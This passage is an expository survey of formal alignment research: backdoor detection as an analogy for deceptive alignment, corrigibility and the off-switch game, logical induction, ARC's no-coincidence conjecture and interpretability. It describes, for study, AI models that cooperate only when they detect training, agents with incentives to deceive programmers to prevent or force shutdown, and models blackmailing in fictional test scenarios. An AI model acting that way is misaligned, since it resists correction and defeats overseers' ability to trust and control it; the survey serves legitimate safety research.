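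The proof is a short hybrid argument. We first replace f with a circuit that uses the punctured key and has the right answer for x* built in. This circuit behaves the same as f, so the obfuscator hides the change. We then flip the built-in answer. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the right answer looks like a random bit, so this change is undetectable too. An efficient defender therefore has almost no advantage over guessing, even when it can see the whole circuit.

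#### Looking at the mechanism

For decision trees, defence is much faster than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time and goes left or right until it reaches a leaf with the answer. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and the tree has at most 1,000 leaves. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth 30 or more with probability at most 2^-30, so the chance that it reaches any leaf that deep is less than one in a million.

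Suppose the attacker may change at most a fraction 2^-60 of inputs. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in f and depth b in f*, the two trees disagree on every input that follows both paths, which is at least a fraction 2^-(a+b) of all inputs. So a + b is at least 60. Since a is almost certainly below 30, b must be above 30. The defender only has to run the tree once on an input and flag it if the leaf is at depth 30 or more.

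Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses information about how the function computed its output. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while it can tell that it is in training and stops cooperating later. In the analogy, f is a cooperative model, f* is a deceptive one, and x* is an input on which f* misbehaves. A defence that trains another model is less attractive here, since the worry is that training produced the deception. They also point out that the analogy is flawed because a random trigger restricts the attacker, while nothing similar restricts how deception might arise in training.

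The defender, though, might know more than the game allows. In the circuit example, anyone who had the original key K could easily detect the backdoor, and developers have records of how they trained their models. Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Christiano and colleagues did their work, has asked whether a short digest of the training process could reveal as much about a model as the full record. Aaronson, who describes Neyman's question, has a possible counterexample based on RSA, in which a useful digest exists but computing it seems to require factoring N. The 2024 paper left open whether circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable, and ARC has since developed its agenda around other problems.

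### Beyond the training data

PAC learning evaluates a hypothesis on the same distribution that supplied the examples. A threshold learner trained only on numbers above 0.2 therefore has no guarantee of classifying 0.1 correctly, just as Agarwal's verifier could not evaluate a system's behavior on untested inputs.

Aaronson regards alignment as largely a problem of generalising to new distributions. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. But it may have given those answers because it recognised a test, and it may act differently on inputs unlike those in its training. PAC learning and VC dimension explained successful generalisation within a single distribution. Aaronson would like theorems that do the same for new distributions, perhaps by appealing to sparsity.

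Kosoy points to the same gap, arguing that an aligned system would need to plan better than any human to protect people from dangerous AI, which would take it far from the human text it learned from. UK AISI adds that infinitely many functions fit any training set, so a model's behaviour outside that set depends on which of these functions its architecture and training method tend to produce.

Regret bounds avoid part of this problem because the learner keeps learning during use. But they limit only the total loss, so, like the average-case guarantee for debate, they allow a single disastrous error.

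Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape the character of Anthropic's model Claude often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents about misaligned AI. The model became less aligned in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after further training. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI.

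Training on situations that resemble a test can also make the test useless. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, this training suppressed blackmail in fictional scenarios without reducing misalignment in separate audits. Anthropic had more success with less direct training in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Older Claude models trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas almost stopped misbehaving in one test where they faced fictional dilemmas themselves.

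Other evidence is more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, researchers already had tests to measure each of the ten problems.

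## Decision theory as a language for alignment

Regret bounds take the reward as given. Decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose between uncertain outcomes, offers a way to write down what the agent wants.

### Preferences as numbers

A lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences between lotteries meet four conditions acts as if it had assigned a number, called a utility, to every outcome and always chose the lottery with the highest expected (that is, average) utility. The conditions are:

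- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C.

The proof shows how to find the utilities. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity implies that any outcome x is as good as a lottery that gives the best outcome with some probability p and the worst otherwise. The utility of x is p. If x has utility 0.7 and y has utility 0.4, independence lets us replace each with its equivalent lottery, so a fair coin flip between x and y is as good as a 55% chance of the best outcome and a 45% chance of the worst. The agent can compare all lotteries in this way.

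We can now define one version of alignment exactly, as the agent maximising the expected value of its user's utility function. But the theorem covers any consistent preferences, including terrible ones, and it provides no method for finding the user's. People may not even have a utility function, since their choices often violate independence, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953.

The theory also makes it easy to derive the danger that an agent has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that an agent with almost any utility function can achieve more if it keeps running.

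### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) asks when an agent would leave its off switch alone. A robot considering an action can bypass the human and act, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and let the human allow it or switch the robot off. The robot wants to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what the action is worth to them.

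Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A human who always decides correctly allows the action only when it is good, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the robot should defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

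Deferring helps only because the human's decision carries information about the action. If somebody pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth −1, less than shutting down.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e,

which is positive only while e is below 3/7, or about 43%. Above that, this robot switches itself off, which is fairly harmless. A more confident robot is more dangerous. If the action is good with probability 0.9, acting is worth 7 and deferring 9 − 11e, so the robot bypasses any human who errs more than 2/11 of the time, or about 18%. A robot that is certain the action is good bypasses anyone who ever errs. This is sometimes right: Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its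 passenger an off switch.

In their own model of human error, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) solves the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't pick an action worth proposing. The game also has only one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out what the action is worth, and then decide for itself.

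Soares and colleagues had already raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty. Suppose programmers tell an agent to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what satisfies them. The agent may study whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it has no uncertainty about whether satisfaction was the right goal.

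### Corrigibility and the shutdown button

Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. They studied a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a utility function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to cause it.
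4. Any agents it builds also obey the button.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The obvious attempt uses the normal utility function U_N if nobody presses the button and another function U_S, which rewards shutting down, if somebody does. Suppose normal operation has utility 10 and the chance of a press is one half. If shutting down has utility 4, the agent expects 7, and it would give up 1 to deceive the programmers into not pressing the button, because it would still have 9. If shutting down has utility 15, the agent expects 12.5 and would give up 1 to make sure somebody presses the button. It might even do something harmful to get itself switched off. Both incentives disappear only if shutting down has utility exactly 10, and the required value changes whenever the agent's prospects change.

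Soares and colleagues therefore tried adjusting the value automatically, using their own variation on Stuart Armstrong's method of utility indifference. If the agent's first action was a, its utility after a press is U_S + f(a), where

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a].

The agent still shuts down after a press, because nothing it does at that point changes f(a). Before a press, both cases have the same expected utility, E[U_N | not pressed, a]. The agent therefore plans as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, which leads to two failures.

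The agent won't make the things it builds respond to the button. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery, and software that responds to the button takes a minute longer to write. The agent won't take the extra minute, however low a value U_S assigns to machines that nobody can stop, because f fully offsets the loss.

It also tries to get itself shut down after bad news. Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent, but it could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10. Armstrong's original version avoids the problem with the machinery, but its agents still act as if they had false beliefs, which can lead them to take bad gambles.

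Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deception, because a penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of influencing people that don't fit the programmers' definition of deception. They thought it unwise to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* presents the failures as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to give up utility maximisation altogether.

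### Nayebi's ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) kept utility maximisation but gave the agent five utilities in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding effects that are hard to reverse, and doing its task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights that prevent it from trading approval, honesty or caution for success at its task. For example, if the task utility lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest possible penalty for side effects is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough.

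Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, every optimal agent of this kind proposes its action and waits, leaves the switch alone, and tells the truth. This follows largely from the definition, since the first utility is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down without asking. The result holds no matter how unreliable the human is. In the example above with e = 0.5, where deferring is worth −1, Hadfield-Menell's robot would switch itself off, but Nayebi's would still defer.

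A corrigible agent can do harm, because it will carry out a harmful plan if its overseer approves everything. Nayebi guarantees a benefit only if shutting down is harmless on average and the overseer is vigilant, meaning that they reject every action they should expect to be worse than shutting down.

The definition gives corrigibility an exact winning condition. The agent fails if it acts or shuts down without approval, lies, or causes a side effect that counts as irreversible. Developers would have to train a model to estimate the five utilities, so Nayebi also bounds the probability of failure when the estimates are imperfect:

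Pr[failure] ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × estimation error).

The constant C shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. For the weights above it is about 11, so a combined error of 0.01 allows failures up to 11% of the time. The estimation error here is the largest error over all possible histories. Nayebi's abstract mentions mean-squared error, but bounding an average of that kind, roughly as PAC learning does, would not be enough for the proof.

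The guarantee becomes much weaker over several steps. The agent discounts rewards by a factor γ per step, and the proof needs γ to be small so that later rewards can't outweigh present safety. Nayebi puts the limit at 1/3 or less unless the designer clips the rewards, but the proof's conditions together require γ to be below 1/9. The fourth weight must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, and that sum is more than four times the fourth weight because each of the first three weights is larger than the fourth. Even at γ = 1/3, the bound on failures after ten steps is about 30,000 times the bound for one step. A separate bound covers gradual loss of control when none of these failures occurs. Over ten steps, it guarantees only that the probability of losing control completely is at most about 95%.

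Nayebi also proves that no single reward function makes an agent corrigible in every environment where it can permanently replace its rewards with a larger constant. But Nayebi's own agent uses a weighted sum, which is also a single reward, so the same argument applies to it. The positive theorems avoid the problem because they assume bounded rewards, which rules out that replacement.

Nayebi repeats Turing's argument to show that no general test of safety exists for arbitrary agents that an attacker has modified, and proposes simulating a limited number of steps instead. This limited test accepts an agent if the estimated probability of a violation is below 1/4. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass, although the definition of safety requires a probability of zero.

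Nayebi calls this the first implementable framework for corrigibility. Holtman had already built a safety layer for utility maximisers in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), along with a simulator and proofs that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile universes".

### The cost of agreeing on many goals

Nayebi's preference for a short list of goals comes partly from a separate result in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026). There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, each of which assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε. Nayebi proves that some objectives and beliefs require on the order of

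M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and send honest messages without noise.

The bound is modest for ordinary numbers of objectives and agents. With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes, times an unspecified constant. It becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives, M, is enormous, for example if every state of the world needs its own objective. In a narrower class of protocols, each bit can change the agents' beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first construct shared prior beliefs in a particular way. For these protocols, the bound also grows with the number of states, and a task with 100 yes-or-no features has 2^100 states. If agents learn by sampling and their beliefs differ only about something that happens once in a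 million cases, they also need about a million samples to discover the difference.

Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should agree on a few objectives, such as the five above. The theorem only partly supports this. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the cases people care about are hard, just as the NP-completeness of the knapsack problem doesn't. Agreement is also weaker than alignment, since an AI system could reach agreement by persuading people to adopt its own estimates.

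### Agents that reason about themselves

All these results assume that the agent can work out the expected utility of each option. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that the standard theory doesn't define expected utility for an agent that is itself part of the world. Their research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute aimed to describe the problem exactly before anyone tried to solve it. They compared this approach to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of all possible continuations. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the ideal player defines what practical chess programs approximate.

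One gap in standard decision theory is how to evaluate actions the agent won't take. A deterministic program outputs exactly one action, so comparing its options means asking what would happen if it did something it won't do. Suppose it plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the program uses standard causal reasoning, it treats the copy's move as fixed. Defecting then always scores higher, so both defect and get 1. But the copy will do whatever the program does, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein ask how a theory should treat an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.

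Another gap appears when an agent designs a more intelligent successor. The agent can't predict everything the successor will do, so it has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on consistency proofs therefore can't fully verify a successor that reasons in the same system.

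Probability theory assumes that reasoners already know every logical consequence of what they believe. But someone who knows a program's code and hasn't run it is usually unsure what it will print, even though the laws of probability require them to be certain.

Soares and Fallenstein chose problems they thought people couldn't safely leave to AI systems. Corrigibility is the clearest case, because a system with reasons to manipulate its makers can't be trusted to work on it.

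### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard for reasoning about logical facts that one hasn't had time to work out. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day, while a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems.

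The reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trading strategy that risks only a limited amount can earn unlimited profits. Suppose it always charged 5 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader who bought one share for each n would earn about 5 cents per share on average, and the total profit would grow without limit. The reasoner must therefore learn to charge about 10 cents, unless some efficient method predicts the digits better. In general, a trader can exploit any efficiently recognisable pattern that the prices don't reflect. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) spells out this argument.

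This closely resembles a cryptographic definition. It covers every efficient adversary, including those nobody has thought of, and its winning condition is exact. The day number serves as the security parameter. The threshold is different, because an efficient trader may make any finite profit, while an efficient adversary may have only a negligible chance of success.

The criterion also needs no unproven assumption like the hardness of factoring. Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm and prove that it meets the criterion. This is possible because the algorithm may take much longer to run than any of the traders it has to withstand. Cryptographers usually can't allow this, since a cipher has to be fast for its honest users.

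Many other properties follow from the criterion. The reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. The second property is some progress on the problem of trusting a successor.

But the criterion concerns only the long run, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for the first 10^100 days and still meet it. Asymptotic definitions in cryptography have the same weakness. Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how soon the prices become good, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no method for choosing what to think about or what to do. The criterion defines good reasoning, which would be just as useful to an agent with harmful goals.

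### Is the theory too ambitious?

A full theory of reasoning with limited computing power would have to specify how accurate a reasoner can be after a given amount of work. That may be as hard as complexity theory. For example, how well an efficient reasoner can estimate whether a knapsack problem has a solution depends on whether P = NP. Whether it can predict the next bit from a supposedly pseudorandom generator depends on whether that generator is secure. If the agenda includes such questions, researchers may not finish it before AI systems become dangerous. They could instead study agents that have unlimited computing power but are still part of their world. This avoids the questions about running time, but it might leave out the problem of trusting one's own later reasoning.

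The objection is much stronger against a theory that gives rates than against a definition. The logical induction criterion makes sense whether or not P = NP. If P = NP, the traders are more powerful and the prices have to be better, but the theorem still holds. Cryptographers likewise defined one-way functions without knowing whether any exist. But a developer who needs to know how wrong an agent's estimates could be on a particular day needs rates.

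## Interpretability as a source of formal definitions

Logical induction and the other definitions from decision theory describe an agent by its bets and choices. Interpretability research instead tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. A network computes in layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common one is ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with 0. Training sets the weights. Developers can read all of them but usually can't tell what a particular weight is for.

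Aaronson poses the formal question of what we can learn in polynomial time from a network's weights beyond what we could learn by running it on inputs of our choice.

Seeing a network's weights can reveal far more than running it. A neuron that receives four bits and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) outputs 1 on the input 1011 and 0 on every other input. A similar neuron with 100 inputs outputs 1 on only one of 2^100 strings. That string is practically impossible to find just by running the neuron, but anyone who can see the weights can read it from their signs, with a 1 for each positive weight and a 0 for each negative one.

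In other cases, reading the weights doesn't help. The knapsack from the Merkle–Hellman example fits into a tiny network. Let

d = 34x₁ + 51x₂ + 58x₃ + 55x₄ + 22x₅ − 147,

and let the network output ReLU(1 − ReLU(d) − ReLU(−d)). The output is 1 if the chosen weights add up to 147, as they do for 10110, and 0 otherwise. A fast method for deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 would therefore solve every knapsack problem, so the question is NP-hard.

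Cryptographic assumptions also limit what inspection can guarantee. If these assumptions hold, an obfuscated circuit can contain a backdoor that inspection can't detect. Both limits concern the worst case, and nobody has shown how hard trained networks typically are to explain.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, turns the question into a precise conjecture. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation, even if they couldn't find a proof.

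The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, whose gates each map their inputs one-to-one onto their outputs. A reversible circuit on 3n bits therefore permutes the set of 3n-bit strings. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

To see how unlikely this is, suppose a random circuit behaves like a random shuffle. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a chance of about 2^-n of giving an output that does too. If these events are roughly independent, the chance that none of them happens is

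(1 − 2^-n)^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a one in 1,024 chance of hitting, and the chance that all of them miss is about 10^-445. For large n, the true proportion of circuits with the property is higher than this calculation gives, because some circuits have it for a simple reason. For instance, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

ARC conjectures that there is always a reason that an efficient algorithm can check. More exactly, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and a certificate, such that:

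1. for every circuit with the property, V accepts some certificate of polynomial length;
2. for 99% of random circuits, V accepts no certificate at all.

The property had to be hard to test by sampling. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check for that by trying a few random inputs and would need no certificate. For the property ARC chose instead, a typical circuit has about 2^n counterexamples among 2^(2n) inputs, so finding one by trial takes about 2^n attempts.

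The 99% condition makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP. Suppose V instead had to reject every circuit that lacks the property. For any list of logical constraints on n bits x, we can build a reversible circuit with two further n-bit inputs, y and z, that leaves everything unchanged if x satisfies the constraints and otherwise flips every bit of z. If z starts as all zeros, it stays that way only when x is a solution. The circuit therefore has the property exactly when the constraints have no solution. V's certificates would then be short proofs that no solution exists, which would make NP equal to coNP.

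Allowing some errors also deals with circuits that have the property by chance. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and thoroughly scrambles the other 2n. Only the 2^n combinations of the middle bits matter, and each has a 2^-n chance of violating the property, so about 37% of these circuits have it by chance. If no visible feature distinguishes them from the rest, V has to accept the rest too. Circuits of this kind are rare enough among random circuits that these errors fit within the permitted 1%.

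ARC calls the calculations above heuristic arguments. They treat events as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so they can be convincing without being proofs. V would check such arguments, much as Lean checks proofs. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics, because a proof would have to rule out pure luck. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

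Even a proof of the conjecture would not settle whether networks have explanations, because V's certificates need not describe a circuit's structure in any recognisable way. But the conjecture gives people who disagree on that question an exact statement to argue about. ARC writes that a refutation might make it lose faith that such explanations exist.

### Which random networks the question suits

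Reversible circuits are very different from neural networks. For networks, the calculation of how rare the coincidence is works only if different inputs give nearly independent outputs. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) found that very wide networks with suitably scaled random Gaussian weights have this property exactly when the activation function σ is nonlinear and its average over a standard Gaussian input is zero.

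The proof follows two inputs through the layers and tracks the correlation k between the network's activity on one and its activity on the other. Each layer changes k to C(k), where C is a power series in k with no negative coefficients. For two uncorrelated inputs, the first step gives

C(0) = (average of σ)² / (average of σ²).

If the average of σ is zero, k stays at 0 if it starts there, and shrinks towards 0 exponentially fast from any other starting value between −1 and 1. Otherwise the inputs become correlated, however different they were at the start.

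ReLU fails this test. For a standard Gaussian input, the average of ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the average of its square is 1/2. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of (1/2π)/(1/2) = 1/π, or about 0.32, after one step. This rises to 0.49 after two steps and 0.60 after three, and continues towards 1. A deep ReLU network with random weights thus gives nearly the same output for every input, so it would hardly be a coincidence if none of its outputs had some property.

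Subtracting 1/√(2π) from ReLU solves the problem. A correlation of 0.5 then falls to 0.43 after one layer and 0.36 after two, and once it is small, each layer multiplies it by about 0.73. (Aaronson's post prints the constant as 1/√π, but with that value the correlation would level off at about 0.29.) The function tanh works without a shift because its positive and negative values cancel. The logistic function is also S-shaped, but it doesn't work without a shift because it runs from 0 to 1 and averages 1/2.

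For networks, the coincidence is that no input makes all n outputs negative. Aaronson's version has 2n input bits, so there are 2^(2n) inputs, each with a 2^-n chance of making every output negative, and the coincidence is as rare as it was for circuits. The conjecture printed in the paper has only n input bits. With n bits, a random function has no all-negative output about 37% of the time, which is far too often for the 99% condition, so the 2n-bit version is the one worth studying.

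The theorem relies on an approximation that ignores some small effects of finite width, and the network may have to be exponentially wider than it is deep. The remaining dependence between outputs is only polynomially small, while for random reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

The paper takes no position on whether the conjecture is true, but Aaronson doubts it. He suspects that when a random network has the unlikely property, the reason is usually inscrutable, as if someone had obfuscated it. Neither side has much evidence. ARC's confidence comes from mathematics, where surprising facts have tended to have explanations, but mathematicians mostly study highly structured objects.

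### Estimating behaviour without sampling

ARC's practical aim is to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector outputs 1 for a catastrophic answer and 0 for any other. The probability of catastrophe is then the detector's average output over the model's answers. Developers could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic answers, but if these are rare, none may appear.

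Knowing a model's structure can reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10^18 runs to estimate the combined probability. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply the results, using about three million runs in total.

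ARC's matching sampling principle generalises this. For every network design, there should be an algorithm that estimates the network's average output from its weights and a short explanation of its structure. Given as much time as N runs of the network take, the algorithm should have a squared error no larger than that of averaging the network's outputs on N random inputs. To stop the explanation from containing the answer, ARC splits the input into two parts. The explanation has to work for a random choice of the first part, and the algorithm estimates the average over the second.

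The algorithm also has to be "mechanistic", roughly meaning that it never assumes that behaviour it hasn't examined resembles behaviour it has. Suppose there is reason to expect an average output of 0 over all n-bit inputs, but the algorithm tries 100 of them and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic method would estimate it as 100/2^n because it has no explanation connecting those 100 inputs to the rest. This is useful when a model behaves well in every test but might behave differently otherwise.

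A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could supply a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't do so yet, because ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic", as it acknowledged in 2026. The requirements on speed and error are exact, so researchers can test whether a method meets them, but they have to judge case by case whether the method counts as mechanistic.

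In 2025 ARC reported methods that perform as well as sampling on several problems with random inputs. One problem is estimating how often a random direction lies within 90 degrees of every direction on a given list. Another is estimating the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte et al., 2026) gives a method that does better than sampling for networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs. The method passes a description of the whole distribution through the network, layer by layer. In the first layer, each neuron's total input is exactly Gaussian. If its variance is 1, the neuron's average output after ReLU is 0.399, by the integral above, whereas sampling would need about 340,000 runs to get within 0.001 of this. In later layers the total inputs are no longer exactly Gaussian,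 so the method also tracks cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian. With cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks like 1/n^K as the width n grows.

One run of the network takes about n² steps, so sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε² for a squared error of ε². Wu and colleagues prove that time proportional to n/ε² is enough on average over random weights, for a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, when ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n². The theorem also requires ε to be noticeable, a condition from cryptography meaning that ε stays above 1/n^k for some fixed k, so it doesn't guarantee negligible error.

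In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling with the same amount of arithmetic when the networks had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling at K = 4. They did especially well on rare events. With the arithmetic of about 5,700 runs, a sampler does worse than guessing zero once the probability is below one in 5,700. Wu and colleagues' method still had a relative error under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that.

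These guarantees cover random weights only. A trained network has structure that somebody would have to find and describe to the algorithm. ARC plans to record this structure during training, partly because an adversary could disguise a finished network. ARC writes that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this step. Until it does, the results are evidence that structure can replace sampling, but they don't estimate the risk from any model that people use.

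### When a simple model explains a network

ARC's explanations could be as long as the network and no easier for people to read. Causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, defines when a simple, understandable model explains what a network does.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c, and names the neurons that are supposed to hold S. The test is to run the network on (1, 2, 3) and on (4, 5, 6), then repeat the first run with those neurons set to their values from the second. If they hold S, which is 9 in the second run, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. A network that first computed b + c would usually give a different answer, even though it adds just as well.

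The simple model is a causal abstraction of the network if every such swap changes the network's output exactly as it changes the simple model's. When the match is imperfect, researchers report the percentage of swaps that give the predicted result. The definition of causal abstraction is as exact as a winning condition in a security game. But researchers can usually try only a sample of the swaps, so they assume the untested ones would turn out the same way, an assumption ARC wants to avoid.

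The definition also depends on how researchers may read S from the network. If they may apply any function to the neurons' activity, the function can do the addition itself. Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under mild assumptions, any network then matches any algorithm. The definition must therefore restrict the function, such as by requiring it to pick out particular neurons. This restriction is only as good as the researchers' reasons for thinking that neurons are the right units.

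### Are neurons the right units?

For years most researchers thought individual neurons weren't the right units to study, because many seemed to mix unrelated concepts. One well-known neuron in an image classifier responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that networks store more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

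Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that this was a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes the apparent mixtures to offshoots that neurons grow during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

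At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) by looking at what neurons contribute to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They describe a neuron that responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but has the same effect on the output for both, which is to promote the word "John".

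So the percentages depend on what counts as one concept. Cammarata says this about the 90% figure, as does *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the essay. The paper adds a more objective test, which is whether a short description predicts when a neuron will be active. Its descriptions distinguished text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The paper also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations for each piece of text increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

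That last result came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% increase in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but their number rose about twentyfold. So a complete explanation of a large model's answer would still involve many neurons, even if each has a clear meaning. Facts don't correspond to single neurons either. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

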